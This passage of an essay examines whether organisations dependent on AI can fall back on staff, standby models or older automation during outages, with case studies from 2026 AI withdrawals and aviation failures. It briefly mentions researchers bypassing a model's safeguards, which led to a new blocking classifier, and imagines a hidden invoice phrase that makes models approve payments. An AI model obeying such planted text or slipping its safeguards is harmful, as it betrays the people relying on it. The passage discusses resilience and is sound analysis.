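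METR's second trial came closer to such a test by accident. METR paid 57 programmers $50 an hour to work on their own projects and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. Others refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 percent told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

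These people had a median of ten years' experience, so most of them could presumably have done the work. They didn't want to spend 20 hours on it when they could use AI again for the next task. An employer facing an outage could insist that they do it. Still, the trial suggests that a return to earlier output would be uneven. People would first drop the tasks where AI saves the most time, and the organisation may badly need some of these.

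A further difficulty is that people who take the work back also take over whatever the AI has already made. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. In one condition, an agent edited the student's code directly. In the other, a chatbot gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

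The students who had used the agent built better games at first but understood their code much less well. Once they lost the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each student's first version, the agent users did worse at extending it. The argument that people can return to their earlier output assumes that they would again start from code, case files or financial models that they or their colleagues had written and understood. A team that takes over a year of agent-written code has to read it first. The students had worked on their games for less than an hour, so this experiment can't show how long the reading would take.

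Skill may suffer as well, though the short-term evidence is mixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, then did three more without help. Some had a chatbot for the first 12 that already had the answers. The chatbot group solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent in the control group, and skipped nearly twice as many. But a rule for excluding weak participants had worked less well in the chatbot group, because people there could get the right answers by asking for them. A second trial fixed this problem and found a smaller gap, with 71 percent solved in the chatbot group and 77 percent in the control group, and no significant difference in skipping.

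A likelier explanation than forgetting fractions in a quarter of an hour is that the control group had just had more practice and the chatbot group had got used to not trying. Participants also received the same pay whether or not their answers were right. Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no harm after it removed the AI, and people with less education did slightly better for having used it. But its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just completed, so they measured what people had learned from that task more than whether they could do another one alone.

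Evidence from longer use is scarcer. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI to help spot them, the detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have made less effort, so lost skill may not explain the whole fall. Even if it does, the doctors kept nearly four fifths of their earlier detection rate, so the loss would be serious for patients but far from total.

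### When the reserve runs out

The reply therefore holds for an organisation that adopted AI recently and kept its staff, but how long it holds depends on what the organisation does next.

The firm with ten analysts used AI to double its output from 100 reports a month to 200. Another firm might keep writing 100 reports a month and reduce its staff to five. If both lose their AI, each loses half its output, but the first firm returns to the 100 reports it wrote before, while the second falls to 50. The first firm's customers once managed with 100 reports, but nobody knows whether the second firm's customers can manage with 50. The second firm could try to rehire the people it dismissed, as Hydro brought back pensioners, but many of them will have found other jobs.

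Even 50 may be too optimistic. Suppose two of the five analysts joined after the firm adopted AI and have never written a report alone. The firm can then count on only 30. Its managers may not notice, because AI can hide the difference between the two groups. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who used the agent submitted equally accurate first versions whether they knew a little or a lot about web programming. The difference in their knowledge showed only when they had to explain the code. An employer that wants to know how many people could do the work unaided has to test them without AI, because headcount and everyday performance won't show it. It can also hire experienced people from elsewhere, but only while other organizations still train them.

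Some work has no earlier output, because people never did it. Some of METR's programmers said that agents had changed the kinds of tasks they attempted. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 412 employees of the software company JetBrains. Technical staff rated the coding agents they used, and 89 percent of these ratings came from people who had also given the agent other work that week, such as analysis, research or planning. People used to do a lot of this themselves, but probably not all of it. The GitHub studies count code, so they would miss most of what such people lose.

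When AI stops doing a task that people never did, output falls to zero. This may not matter, since the organisation once managed without the task. A shop that started answering customers' emails at three in the morning can stop. It becomes a problem when something else comes to depend on the new task. If a hospital sends patients home early because AI monitors them there, it can't just stop monitoring them, and it may no longer have the beds to take them back.

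An organisation can prevent most of this by keeping more staff than it needs on an ordinary day, making newcomers do some work without AI, and not building essential services on tasks that only AI can do. But each of these measures costs money, and the organisation then has to maintain its fallback deliberately because it is no longer simply left over from earlier ways of working.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

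Even a careful organisation may decide against spending that money, because in Gan and Gan's model a better automated checker makes extra human skill less useful while the checker is working. This happens because the checker's evidence that a piece of work contains an error adds to the evidence from skilled people. When the checker fails, only the skilled people's evidence is left, along with a little that anyone could find without training.

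In the units that Gan and Gan use, the share of errors caught is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645)

where K is human skill, C is the strength of the checker and 0.25 is the evidence available to anyone. Φ converts the result into a share between 0 and 1, using the normal distribution. The 1.645 comes from holding false alarms at 5 percent of sound work, because otherwise people could catch every error by rejecting everything. Evidence has diminishing returns here: the more of it there already is, the less a further unit adds.

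Suppose an organisation can raise its skill from 2 to 3 by giving its staff more practice. The formula gives the following results for these values and two of the checker strengths from Gan and Gan's illustration.

| Checker | Errors caught per 1,000 with skill of 2 | With skill of 3 | Gain from the extra skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working (C = 0) | 442 | 563 | about 120 |
| Weak (C = 2.25) | 683 | 758 | about 75 |
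| Strong (C = 16) | 996 | 997 | about 1 |

The extra skill helps most when the checker has stopped, but the checker works most of the time. If it fails 20 percent of the time, as Gan and Gan assume, the extra skill catches on average 84 more errors per 1,000 alongside the weak checker and only 25 more alongside the strong one. An organisation that requires a gain of at least 50 errors per 1,000 to justify the practice will adopt it with the weak checker but not with the strong one. When the strong checker then fails, its staff will catch 442 errors per 1,000 instead of the 563 they would have caught with practice. If the checker fails only 1 percent of the time, the gap is wider, with a gain of about 75 errors per 1,000 alongside the weak checker and 2 or 3 alongside the strong one.

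This example covers a single decision, but in Gan and Gan's full illustration the organisation decides again every period. It loses 15 percent of its skill each period unless it renews that skill, new training takes effect one period later, and outages tend to persist. This is why the organisation with the best checker has so little skill left when an outage starts.

The result depends most on the assumption that people add something while the checker is working. If their skill mattered only during outages, the extra unit of skill would catch the same 120 or so errors per 1,000 during an outage whichever checker the organisation had, and improving the checker would not by itself make that skill less valuable. The model therefore fits a team that reviews code alongside an AI reviewer better than it fits work that people have handed over completely. Once they have handed it over, their skill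 adds nothing on an ordinary day, and the reason to pay for it weakens mainly as outages become rarer.

The model also assumes that nobody times errors to coincide with an outage and that the organisation knows when the checker has failed, which rules out silent degradation. If the organisation's limit on false alarms is below about 2.3 percent of sound work, skill and a weak checker can make each other more valuable over some range, because together they may reach a threshold that neither would reach alone.

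The organisation in the model could keep a reserve of skill anyway. Gan and Gan calculate the added cost of always holding enough skill to catch at least half of all errors without the checker. With their two weaker checkers there is no added cost, because the organisation already chooses to hold that much. With the strongest, the reserve raises the combined cost of errors and upkeep by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. That is still far below the 1.203 for the organisation with the middle checker.

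These figures assume that the organisation bears all the harm from the errors it misses. If other people bear most of it, the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50 percent for one that bears it all.

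## The reply that another machine is the fallback

When the insurer's AI claims agents stop working one morning, a weaker AI system could settle claims until they return, so the insurer need not rely only on its remaining supervisors. Someone who makes this reply can accept that the insurer has permanently lost its old claims department and still deny that it has lost its degraded mode.

The standby could be an older model, a cheaper one from another company, or one the insurer runs on its own computers. It could also be ordinary software that applies fixed rules, like the reserve payment-monitoring rules in one of Shelby's examples. Aircraft that pilots cannot fly without computers have long carried spare computers on the same principle.

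A machine has some advantages over a person as a fallback. People lose skill when they don't practise, as Bainbridge's operators did, but a stored model works as well after a year of disuse as it did before. It can process far more claims than a handful of supervisors can. It can make open-ended judgments without a written procedure, though less well than the usual model. The insurer can measure this gap by giving the standby last month's claims and comparing the two models' decisions.

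None of this refutes the premises of the original argument, which are that people forget the work or are too few to do it. Those premises show at most that the insurer can't go back to doing claims by hand. The conclusion that it has no degraded mode at all also depends on assuming that the fallback must be human.

### How a standby takes over

Software that uses one AI provider directly tends to depend on details of that provider's service, such as how to log in and format a request. The usual remedy is a gateway, a layer of software between the organisation's programs and the models. The insurer's claims software sends every request to the gateway in one standard form, and the gateway translates it for whichever model is in use. The insurer can then switch models by changing a setting in the gateway, without changing the claims software.

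The gateway can also switch models automatically. A simple rule might switch to the next model on a list if more than 5 percent of requests fail within a minute or if answers take longer than 30 seconds, and try the usual model again every few minutes. Such a rule detects a provider that stops or slows down, but not one whose answers get worse while still arriving on time.

Another provider's model is enough for many purposes, but the insurer still depends on an outside company. For more protection, it can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it up, and run it on computers it owns or rents. A provider's outage will not stop that model, but the insurer needs enough computers to run it, and most of them will be idle on an ordinary day. If it pays for only enough to handle 300 of its 1,000 daily claims, it will also need load shedding, processing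 claims from families in hotels first and claims for damp carpets later.

The fallback also needs rules for what the weaker model may decide. The insurer might let it pay claims below £1,000 where the policy plainly applies, but never refuse a claim, since a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment of that size. All other claims would go to a supervisor or wait for the usual model.

Another model can serve as the fallback only if somebody has set it up beforehand. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that an application tied to one provider won't switch by itself, and that coding tools may stay down until engineers reroute them. Ticong suggests testing the fallback by taking the main model out of a workflow for a while on an ordinary day. Employees should be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting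 their prompts, or waiting for an engineer. Handing over half-finished work seems especially likely to fail. If the agents were halfway through a claim, the standby would need their notes in a form it can use.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose a programming team tests two models on the same coding tasks. Its usual model passes 85 percent, and the open-weight model it keeps as a standby passes 65 percent.

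By this measure, if the team had to fall back on the standby, it would still complete about three quarters of what its AI completes (65 ÷ 85 = 76 percent). Few organisations could give such an exact figure for what their staff would achieve without AI.

But the same scores look worse to the people who deal with the failures. Out of 100 tasks a day, the usual model leaves 15 undone and the standby leaves 35. If the team's programmers can finish 20 such tasks a day, they have time to spare with the usual model but fall another 15 tasks behind each day with the standby. To keep up, the team would have to accept only 57 tasks a day, with the standby completing 37 and the programmers 20. The degraded mode then runs at 57 percent of normal, limited as much by the programmers' capacity as by the model.

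This calculation assumes that the team can tell which tasks have failed. In programming, automated tests often show this. But a wrongly paid insurance claim may look just like a correctly paid one, so an insurer could not simply hand the failures to its supervisors. It also couldn't apply the 76 percent from a coding test to claims, so it would have to run the comparison on its own work.

### Two models withdrawn, June 2026

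The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed substitution under the easiest conditions. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted cyberdefence partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

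The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said customers could still use all its other models. The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

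Most of the programmers Hua tracked moved to Opus 4.8, and their output held steady. Opus 4.8 comes close to being a natural degraded mode. It falls outside the strict definition because it was left over from earlier AI, not from manual work. But like the café's notepad arithmetic, it was already available to its users, who had not built it as a safeguard. So the claim that every fallback has to be built deliberately is too strong for an organisation that loses only the newest model. This fallback may not last long, though, because providers retire their older models.

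The June order was also an easy test in other ways. Customers had not had time to build much around Fable 5. The government named two models and left the company's other products alone. If it had named the company, a standby from the same provider would have become unavailable too.

Anthropic has since made Opus 4.8 a fallback for individual requests. The order came after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block their technique. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The notice gives the user a reason to check the answer more carefully. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding than before, so some ordinary work now goes to the weaker model.

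### Three providers down at once, September 2026

A standby from another company would have protected customers in June even if Anthropic had lost all its models, but on September 3, 2026, it would have protected some of them for only a few minutes. Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceX's chatbot Grok all failed that morning. The failures began within 80 minutes of one another and also affected the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail together.

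The times below are Eastern and come from the companies' incident records, as reported by ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Ticong.

| Service | Trouble began | Service restored | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:23 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
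| Grok | 9:30 a.m. | 1:07 p.m. | An outage at SpaceX's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 a.m. | 12:15 p.m. | A "routing error" |

By Ticong's count, all three had problems at once for 93 minutes. A firm that normally used Claude and kept ChatGPT in reserve would have had a working standby for the first 80 minutes, then none for about an hour and a half. With Grok in reserve, the standby would have lasted seven minutes. These figures assume the worst case, because the companies mostly reported higher error rates and some requests still got through.

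The failure at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, may have brought down Claude as well as Grok. ITPro had reported in May that Anthropic was renting all of the data centre's capacity, and on the day of the outage SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners". But SpaceX did not name the partners, and Anthropic, which also uses computers from several other companies, did not say whose infrastructure had failed. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services reported no downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, told ITPro that its services were running normally. Nobody has established a common cause, and CircleID leaves open the possibility that the timing was a coincidence.

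Some users on X speculated that ChatGPT failed because people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to it. OpenAI blamed a routing error and didn't mention extra traffic, and the delay of more than an hour is no better evidence for a rush of users than for an unrelated fault.

Still, such an overload could happen, and automatic rerouting would make it more likely. Suppose three providers of equal size each have 20 percent spare capacity. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each remaining provider faces 150 percent of its usual demand but can meet only 120 percent. A gateway that works well for one firm could therefore work badly if every firm had one, because all the firms would switch at once.

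Google's Gemini may have stayed up throughout the September failures. Users complained of slow or failed responses, but Google did not confirm an outage, and CircleID found none in the service history of Google's cloud. A downloaded model on a firm's own computers would presumably have kept working too, so the failures count against one way of choosing a standby more than against using a machine as one.

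### How a shared cause defeats a second provider

Two AI providers can both fail from a single cause, as Hydro's order records and email did, if they share a data centre, a chip supplier or a legal jurisdiction. The customer's own systems may add another shared point of failure. If the customer reaches every model through one gateway, a fault in that gateway cuts it off from all of them.

Even a few shared causes of failure remove most of the benefit of a second provider. If each provider is down 1 percent of the time, about 88 hours a year, and their failures are independent, both are down together for 0.01 percent of the time, or 53 minutes a year. A second contract would then cut downtime a hundredfold.

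Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from causes that bring down both. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction. The share of time with neither provider is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is each provider's downtime and β is the shared fraction. With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the shared part comes to 0.001 and the coincidental part to 0.000081. Together they make about 9.5 hours a year, nearly eleven times as long as with independent failures. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes, so a third provider exposed to the same causes hardly helps.

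| Fallback | Hours a year with no model at all |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| A second provider, failures independent | 0.9 |
| A second provider, a tenth of downtime shared | 9.5 |
| A second and a third provider, a tenth of downtime shared by all | 8.8 |
| A model on the firm's own computers, down 5 percent of the time but sharing nothing with the provider | 4.4 |

The last row is the most useful for choosing a standby. The firm's own model fails five times as often as a commercial provider, yet in the realistic case it leaves the firm without AI for less than half as long as the second provider does. A firm should therefore check what the main system and the standby have in common before comparing their reliability. This includes where they run, because a local model in the same rented data centre as the provider's model is not independent of it.

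The same arithmetic suggests how surprising the September failures were. If three independent providers were each down 1 percent of the time, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year, and it would take about 177 years to accumulate 93 minutes. That makes coincidence hard to believe. But if each were down 3 percent of the time, they would overlap for about 14 minutes a year and reach 93 minutes in less than seven years. Both percentages are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If Memphis did bring down both Claude and Grok, only ChatGPT's failure would have to be a coincidence.

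### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The June and September failures lasted days or hours, but the US Department of Defense had to replace Claude permanently, in places where it had no other model to use.

Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, feared that the model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. He described the department as "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to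 stop using the company's products.

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on those networks, told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another is simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The difficulty was replacing what people had built around the model and learned about it. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, because Maven ran on instructions and workflows that its makers had written with Claude Code. Any replacement model also had to pass the military's security reviews.

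Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on automation, saw a further risk in switching models. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and operators learn over months which answers to check twice. After a switch from Claude, they may keep checking for its mistakes and miss the new model's. A standby with the same test score as the usual model could therefore be more dangerous for a while, and a gateway would not prevent that.

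Two weeks into the phase-out, Reuters reported in Air Force Times that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others were delaying the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows, and one federal agency planned to wait in the hope of a settlement. Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start moving military operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

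The deadline passed in early September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that on September 10 Michael put the transition at about 90 percent complete. Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved "months ago", and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the ban on September 25. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had moved Maven to other models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, covers an interview that month in which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said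 Claude had "already been replaced" without any operational impact.

The Pentagon built a machine fallback where it had none, much faster than Saunders had expected. One reason may be that OpenAI and xAI, SpaceX's AI business, were already on their way into the classified networks in March. It is harder to judge whether the replacements are as good. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. But he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, Sankar's company sells Maven, and neither man gave measurements.

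An anonymous official was much less positive, telling Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email. A better model would not have removed those restrictions, so the comparison doesn't measure the ban's effect.

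The replacement was possible because Claude kept running during the phase-out, including in the war with Iran, which gave engineers time to prepare its successors. If it had stopped on March 3, as Fable 5 stopped on June 12, the classified networks would have had no other model ready for at least a month, and staff would have had to rely on Excel and whatever they could still do unaided. Michael had worried about that sort of sudden loss. The case is good evidence that an organisation can build a fallback, and also that a very large and well-funded one did not already have one.

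Michael now wants several models, all on the same terms, for redundancy. But an article on the website Live in the Future argues that layers that hide the model make it easy to change models but "do not create new models to swap to". If the Pentagon moves most of its work from Claude to OpenAI's models, a crisis at OpenAI would take away Maven's model and whatever else already ran on OpenAI's systems. The number of contracts then matters less than how evenly the department divides its work between them, and whether each provider could take on the others' work at short notice.

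### What another model cannot cover

In all these cases people still trusted AI in general and wanted to go on using it. A second model is no help if they stop trusting all models at once. Suppose researchers discover that a pattern of words, hidden in an invoice, makes every leading model approve payment. The insurer's standby is then as suspect as the model it would replace. In the earlier calculation, the shared fraction for this kind of failure is close to 1.

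Models from different companies share weaknesses and abilities. When Anthropic examined the report behind the June order, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic offered this as evidence that Fable 5 posed no special danger. It also warned that applying the order's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases of the most advanced models. A government that took the danger more seriously could have restricted many of the substitutes as well, though it could not easily have recalled the copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

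Unlike other machine fallbacks, fixed software can keep working when nobody trusts AI. An insurer could write a rule that immediately pays £500 on any burst-pipe claim from a customer with a current policy and leaves the rest for later. This would help the family in the hotel, although it would also pay some people who have only a slow leak. The service would be cruder than the one the agents provided, and people would have to settle the disputed claims, which need the most judgment.

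A general withdrawal of AI, whether by law or by public choice, leaves only such software, people and safe stops. This limits how far substitution can answer the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a society dependent on AI cannot credibly threaten to withdraw it. An organisation with four AI providers can credibly threaten to leave any one of them, which strengthens its bargaining position with each, but it is no better able to give up AI altogether than an organisation with one provider. It may even be less able, if having four providers makes its managers feel safe enough to dismiss the last claims handlers.

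## The reply that older automation often had no working fallback either

The original argument contrasts AI with older machines whose work people could take over when the machines broke down. The reply is that people often couldn't, either because a machine did far more work than the remaining staff could manage or because it did tasks that no person had ever done. If so, AI differs from older automation only in degree, and an organisation that hands its drafting and judging to AI is in roughly the position that airlines and air traffic services have been in for decades.

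The Norsk Hydro case only partly supports the reply, because some of the company's plants stopped while others carried on by hand. Aviation offers better evidence, and official investigators have examined one aviation failure almost minute by minute.

### A flight from Los Angeles to Paris

Before an airliner crosses controlled airspace, the airline files a flight plan giving the aircraft's type, speed and route. The route is a list of named positions on the map, called waypoints. In Europe, the plans go to Eurocontrol, an agency that adds more waypoints and forwards each plan to the countries on the route. NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK, receives them at its centre in Swanwick, Hampshire. There a system called FPRSA-R extracts the British part of each route and passes it to the database that supplies the controllers' screens.

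At 8:32 a.m. on August 28, 2023, a bank holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, FPRSA-R received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the UK regulator appointed, describes how the software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for where it would leave. It rejected two candidate exit points because Eurocontrol had added them and they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville, in northern France, whose code is DVL. That code was in the original plan, but it referred to Devil's Lake, North Dakota. As a result, the software produced a route that left the UK long before entering it.

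The software was designed to shut down if it couldn't process a plan, so that it would never send wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. The two machines had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which would have protected them against a fire or a power cut. But they ran the same software, so this was a common-mode failure.

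NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left the necessary step out of the code. The omission had done no harm in the previous 15 million flight plans. Engineers took hours to find the fault, partly because another system sent the same plan again each time they reconnected FPRSA-R. They contacted Frequentis Comsoft more than four hours after the failure, and the company found a solution within about half an hour. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m.

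### Sixty plans an hour

In the meantime, staff typed flight plans into the database by hand. The controllers' manual contained fallback procedures for such a failure, and staff had trained for them (NATS, 2023). According to the company's later investigation, staff had processed flight plans mostly by hand until 2004, and every shift on the day of the failure was fully staffed with qualified people (NATS).

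Swanwick also had seven terminals for typing in plans, because staff used them on ordinary days to correct the few plans that the software rejected. The equipment and the skill existed for a reason other than backup, much like the boiler's manual mode. Alarms made the failure obvious at once. NATS met most of the boiler example's conditions for a natural degraded mode, and it had added written procedures and training.

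But staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour, or one every seven minutes or so at each terminal if all seven were in use. That was well below the normal rate, for which published figures range from about 400 to 900 an hour.

| Rate per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 900 | Flight plans the software processes at peak periods |
| 700 to 800 | Flight plans it processes at typical busy times |
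| About 480 | Flights expected when NATS first set limits, since it put 360 at about 75 percent of demand |
| 314 | Flights forecast for August 28, averaged over 24 hours |
| 60 | Flight plans staff can enter by hand |

The processing rates are probably higher than the numbers of flights because airlines often change their plans and the software has to process each change. A rate of 400 an hour is plausible as an average that includes quieter hours, while 800 describes a busy hour. Manual entry therefore ran at about 15 percent of the average rate and 7 or 8 percent of the busy rate. August 28 was a busy day, so 7 or 8 percent is the fairer estimate.

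The shortage did not affect flights immediately, because the database holds plans for the next four hours. But the stored plans became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route, and staff had to spend most of their time updating the plans of aircraft already in the air. NATS therefore limited traffic well before the stored plans ran out. It allowed 360 flights an hour from 11:00 a.m., 60 from 12:30 p.m. and 30 from 1:00 p.m. The last limit was half the rate at which staff could type in plans, because they first had to enter updates for the growing number of aircraft that neighbouring countries reported would soon reach the UK.

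Controllers still had radar and radio and continued to guide the aircraft in UK airspace. NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure. Staff also identified 365 flights that could safely operate beyond the limits. Over the whole day, 5,592 flights used UK airspace, about a quarter fewer than the 7,536 forecast. The drop wasn't larger because of the stored plans, the long-haul flights that had already left, and the return of the software in the afternoon. Even so, the failure affected more than 700,000 people, some of them for days, and the panel estimated its total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

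This fallback kept aircraft safe, which is NATS's main legal duty, but it failed many of the people who had booked flights, so whether it worked depends on which service it was meant to continue. Once the software was running again, it processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes. Typing in the same plans by hand would have taken 32 hours, assuming the expected 480 flights an hour.

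NATS could have built a larger manual fallback. It estimated that about 200 extra staff, on duty around the clock during the busiest seven months of the year, could do 80 percent of the software's work for £10.75 million a year. The failure cost as much as seven to nine years of those wages, so even if the staff could have prevented all the harm, they would have been worth the money only if such failures happened at least that often. NATS also argued that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified the staff, but told NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving. The Civil Aviation Authority's progress report, *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (December 2025), lists this as one of only two recommendations out of 34 still open.

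### Two American ground stops

An American failure earlier in 2023 shows even more clearly that a manual method can work at low volume but fail at high volume. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) system that sends pilots safety notices, for instance about closed runways, failed at 8:28 p.m. one day in January. According to the Associated Press' *How NOTAM caused widespread flight disruptions*, few flights were leaving at that hour, so pilots could get the information verbally. By daybreak, the people giving the briefings knew as much as they had the night before, but there were too many departures to brief pilots individually, so the FAA stopped flights across the country.

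The next nationwide ground stop came on November 13, 2026, and lasted nearly five hours. Old equipment in the FAA's telecommunications network became overloaded while a contractor was replacing copper wire with fibre, and the overload caused gaps in radio contact and radar. The disruption affected 17 air traffic centres, and investigators still hadn't found its root cause three days later, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The FAA's new AI system for predicting problems in the sky played no part because it wasn't connected to the equipment that failed.

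There was a manual procedure, but it covered only aircraft already in the air. More than 3,500 were flying when the stop began. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said they landed safely using "well-known procedures" (Associated Press, *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*, 2026). He didn't describe them, but long-standing American rules tell pilots who lose radio contact what route and altitude to fly, so that controllers can predict where they will go. At least 827 flights turned back or went to another airport, according to a report that night (Associated Press, *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop*, 2026).

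The FAA's fallback for aircraft on the ground was to stop departures safely rather than handle them by hand, which protected passengers but ended the service. Lin (2026), in *Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore*, reports that airline ground crews using radios and paper slowed the recovery, which involved nearly 18,000 cancellations.

### When Southwest lost track of its crews

Typing in flight plans and reading out safety notices are clerical tasks, so someone could object that they are little like the work people give to AI. The collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022 is a closer comparison because the work affected was planning. An airline has to assign pilots and cabin crew to each aircraft based on where they are, what they are qualified to fly and how many more hours they may legally work. At Southwest, software normally did much of this.

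When a severe winter storm hit much of the United States just before Christmas, cancellations left crews in the wrong places faster than the software could repair the schedule. Schedulers tried to match crews to aircraft by hand. Crew members phoned in to say where they were, and some waited on hold for hours. Andrew Watterson, then Southwest's chief operating officer, told employees that schedulers had come close to a solution several times, but each time another disruption undid their work.

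This is a worse kind of failure than the one at Swanwick. A typist who works at a tenth of the software's speed still enters a tenth of the plans, but a schedule is useful only while it matches the positions of crews and aircraft. If schedulers need eight hours to finish one and something important changes every four, they may never finish. Southwest recovered through large-scale load shedding, cutting its flights to roughly a third of normal for several days so that schedulers could catch up.

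The US Department of Transportation found that Southwest had cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, and in December 2023 it imposed a $140 million penalty. It faulted the airline for an overwhelmed call centre, late notifications and slow refunds. Its findings show how large the failure was, but the explanation of what went wrong in the scheduling office comes mainly from Southwest.

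### Aircraft that people cannot fly alone

NATS and Southwest had at least inherited some way of doing the work by hand. Designers of some military and experimental aircraft knew from the start that pilots would have no manual fallback. The X-29, an American research aircraft that first flew in 1984, had forward-swept wings that made it so unstable that its computers had to adjust the control surfaces up to 40 times a second, which no pilot could do. The F-16 fighter, which entered service in the late 1970s, also relies on computers for stability and has no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces.

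The X-29 carried three digital flight computers, each with an analogue backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two kept working. If a second failed, the aircraft switched to the analogue system, which could survive the loss of one of its three channels. The analogue circuits did not run the digital computers' software, so a programming error could not disable both. NASA judged total failure about as likely as a mechanical failure in an ordinary aircraft's controls.

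NATS's backup lacked this protection. The company uses different software in the main and backup systems for radio and radar, but it told the panel that doing the same for flight plans would cost too much to develop and test. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any other air traffic service that did so.

These aircraft are the reply's best evidence that dependence on machines is nothing new, since pilots have for decades trusted their lives to automation whose work they can't do themselves. But engineers had to build the entire fallback, so the aircraft also support the claim that a system can lack a natural degraded mode. They show only that such a system can still be safe if designers can afford independent backups and test them thoroughly.

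### What is still different about AI

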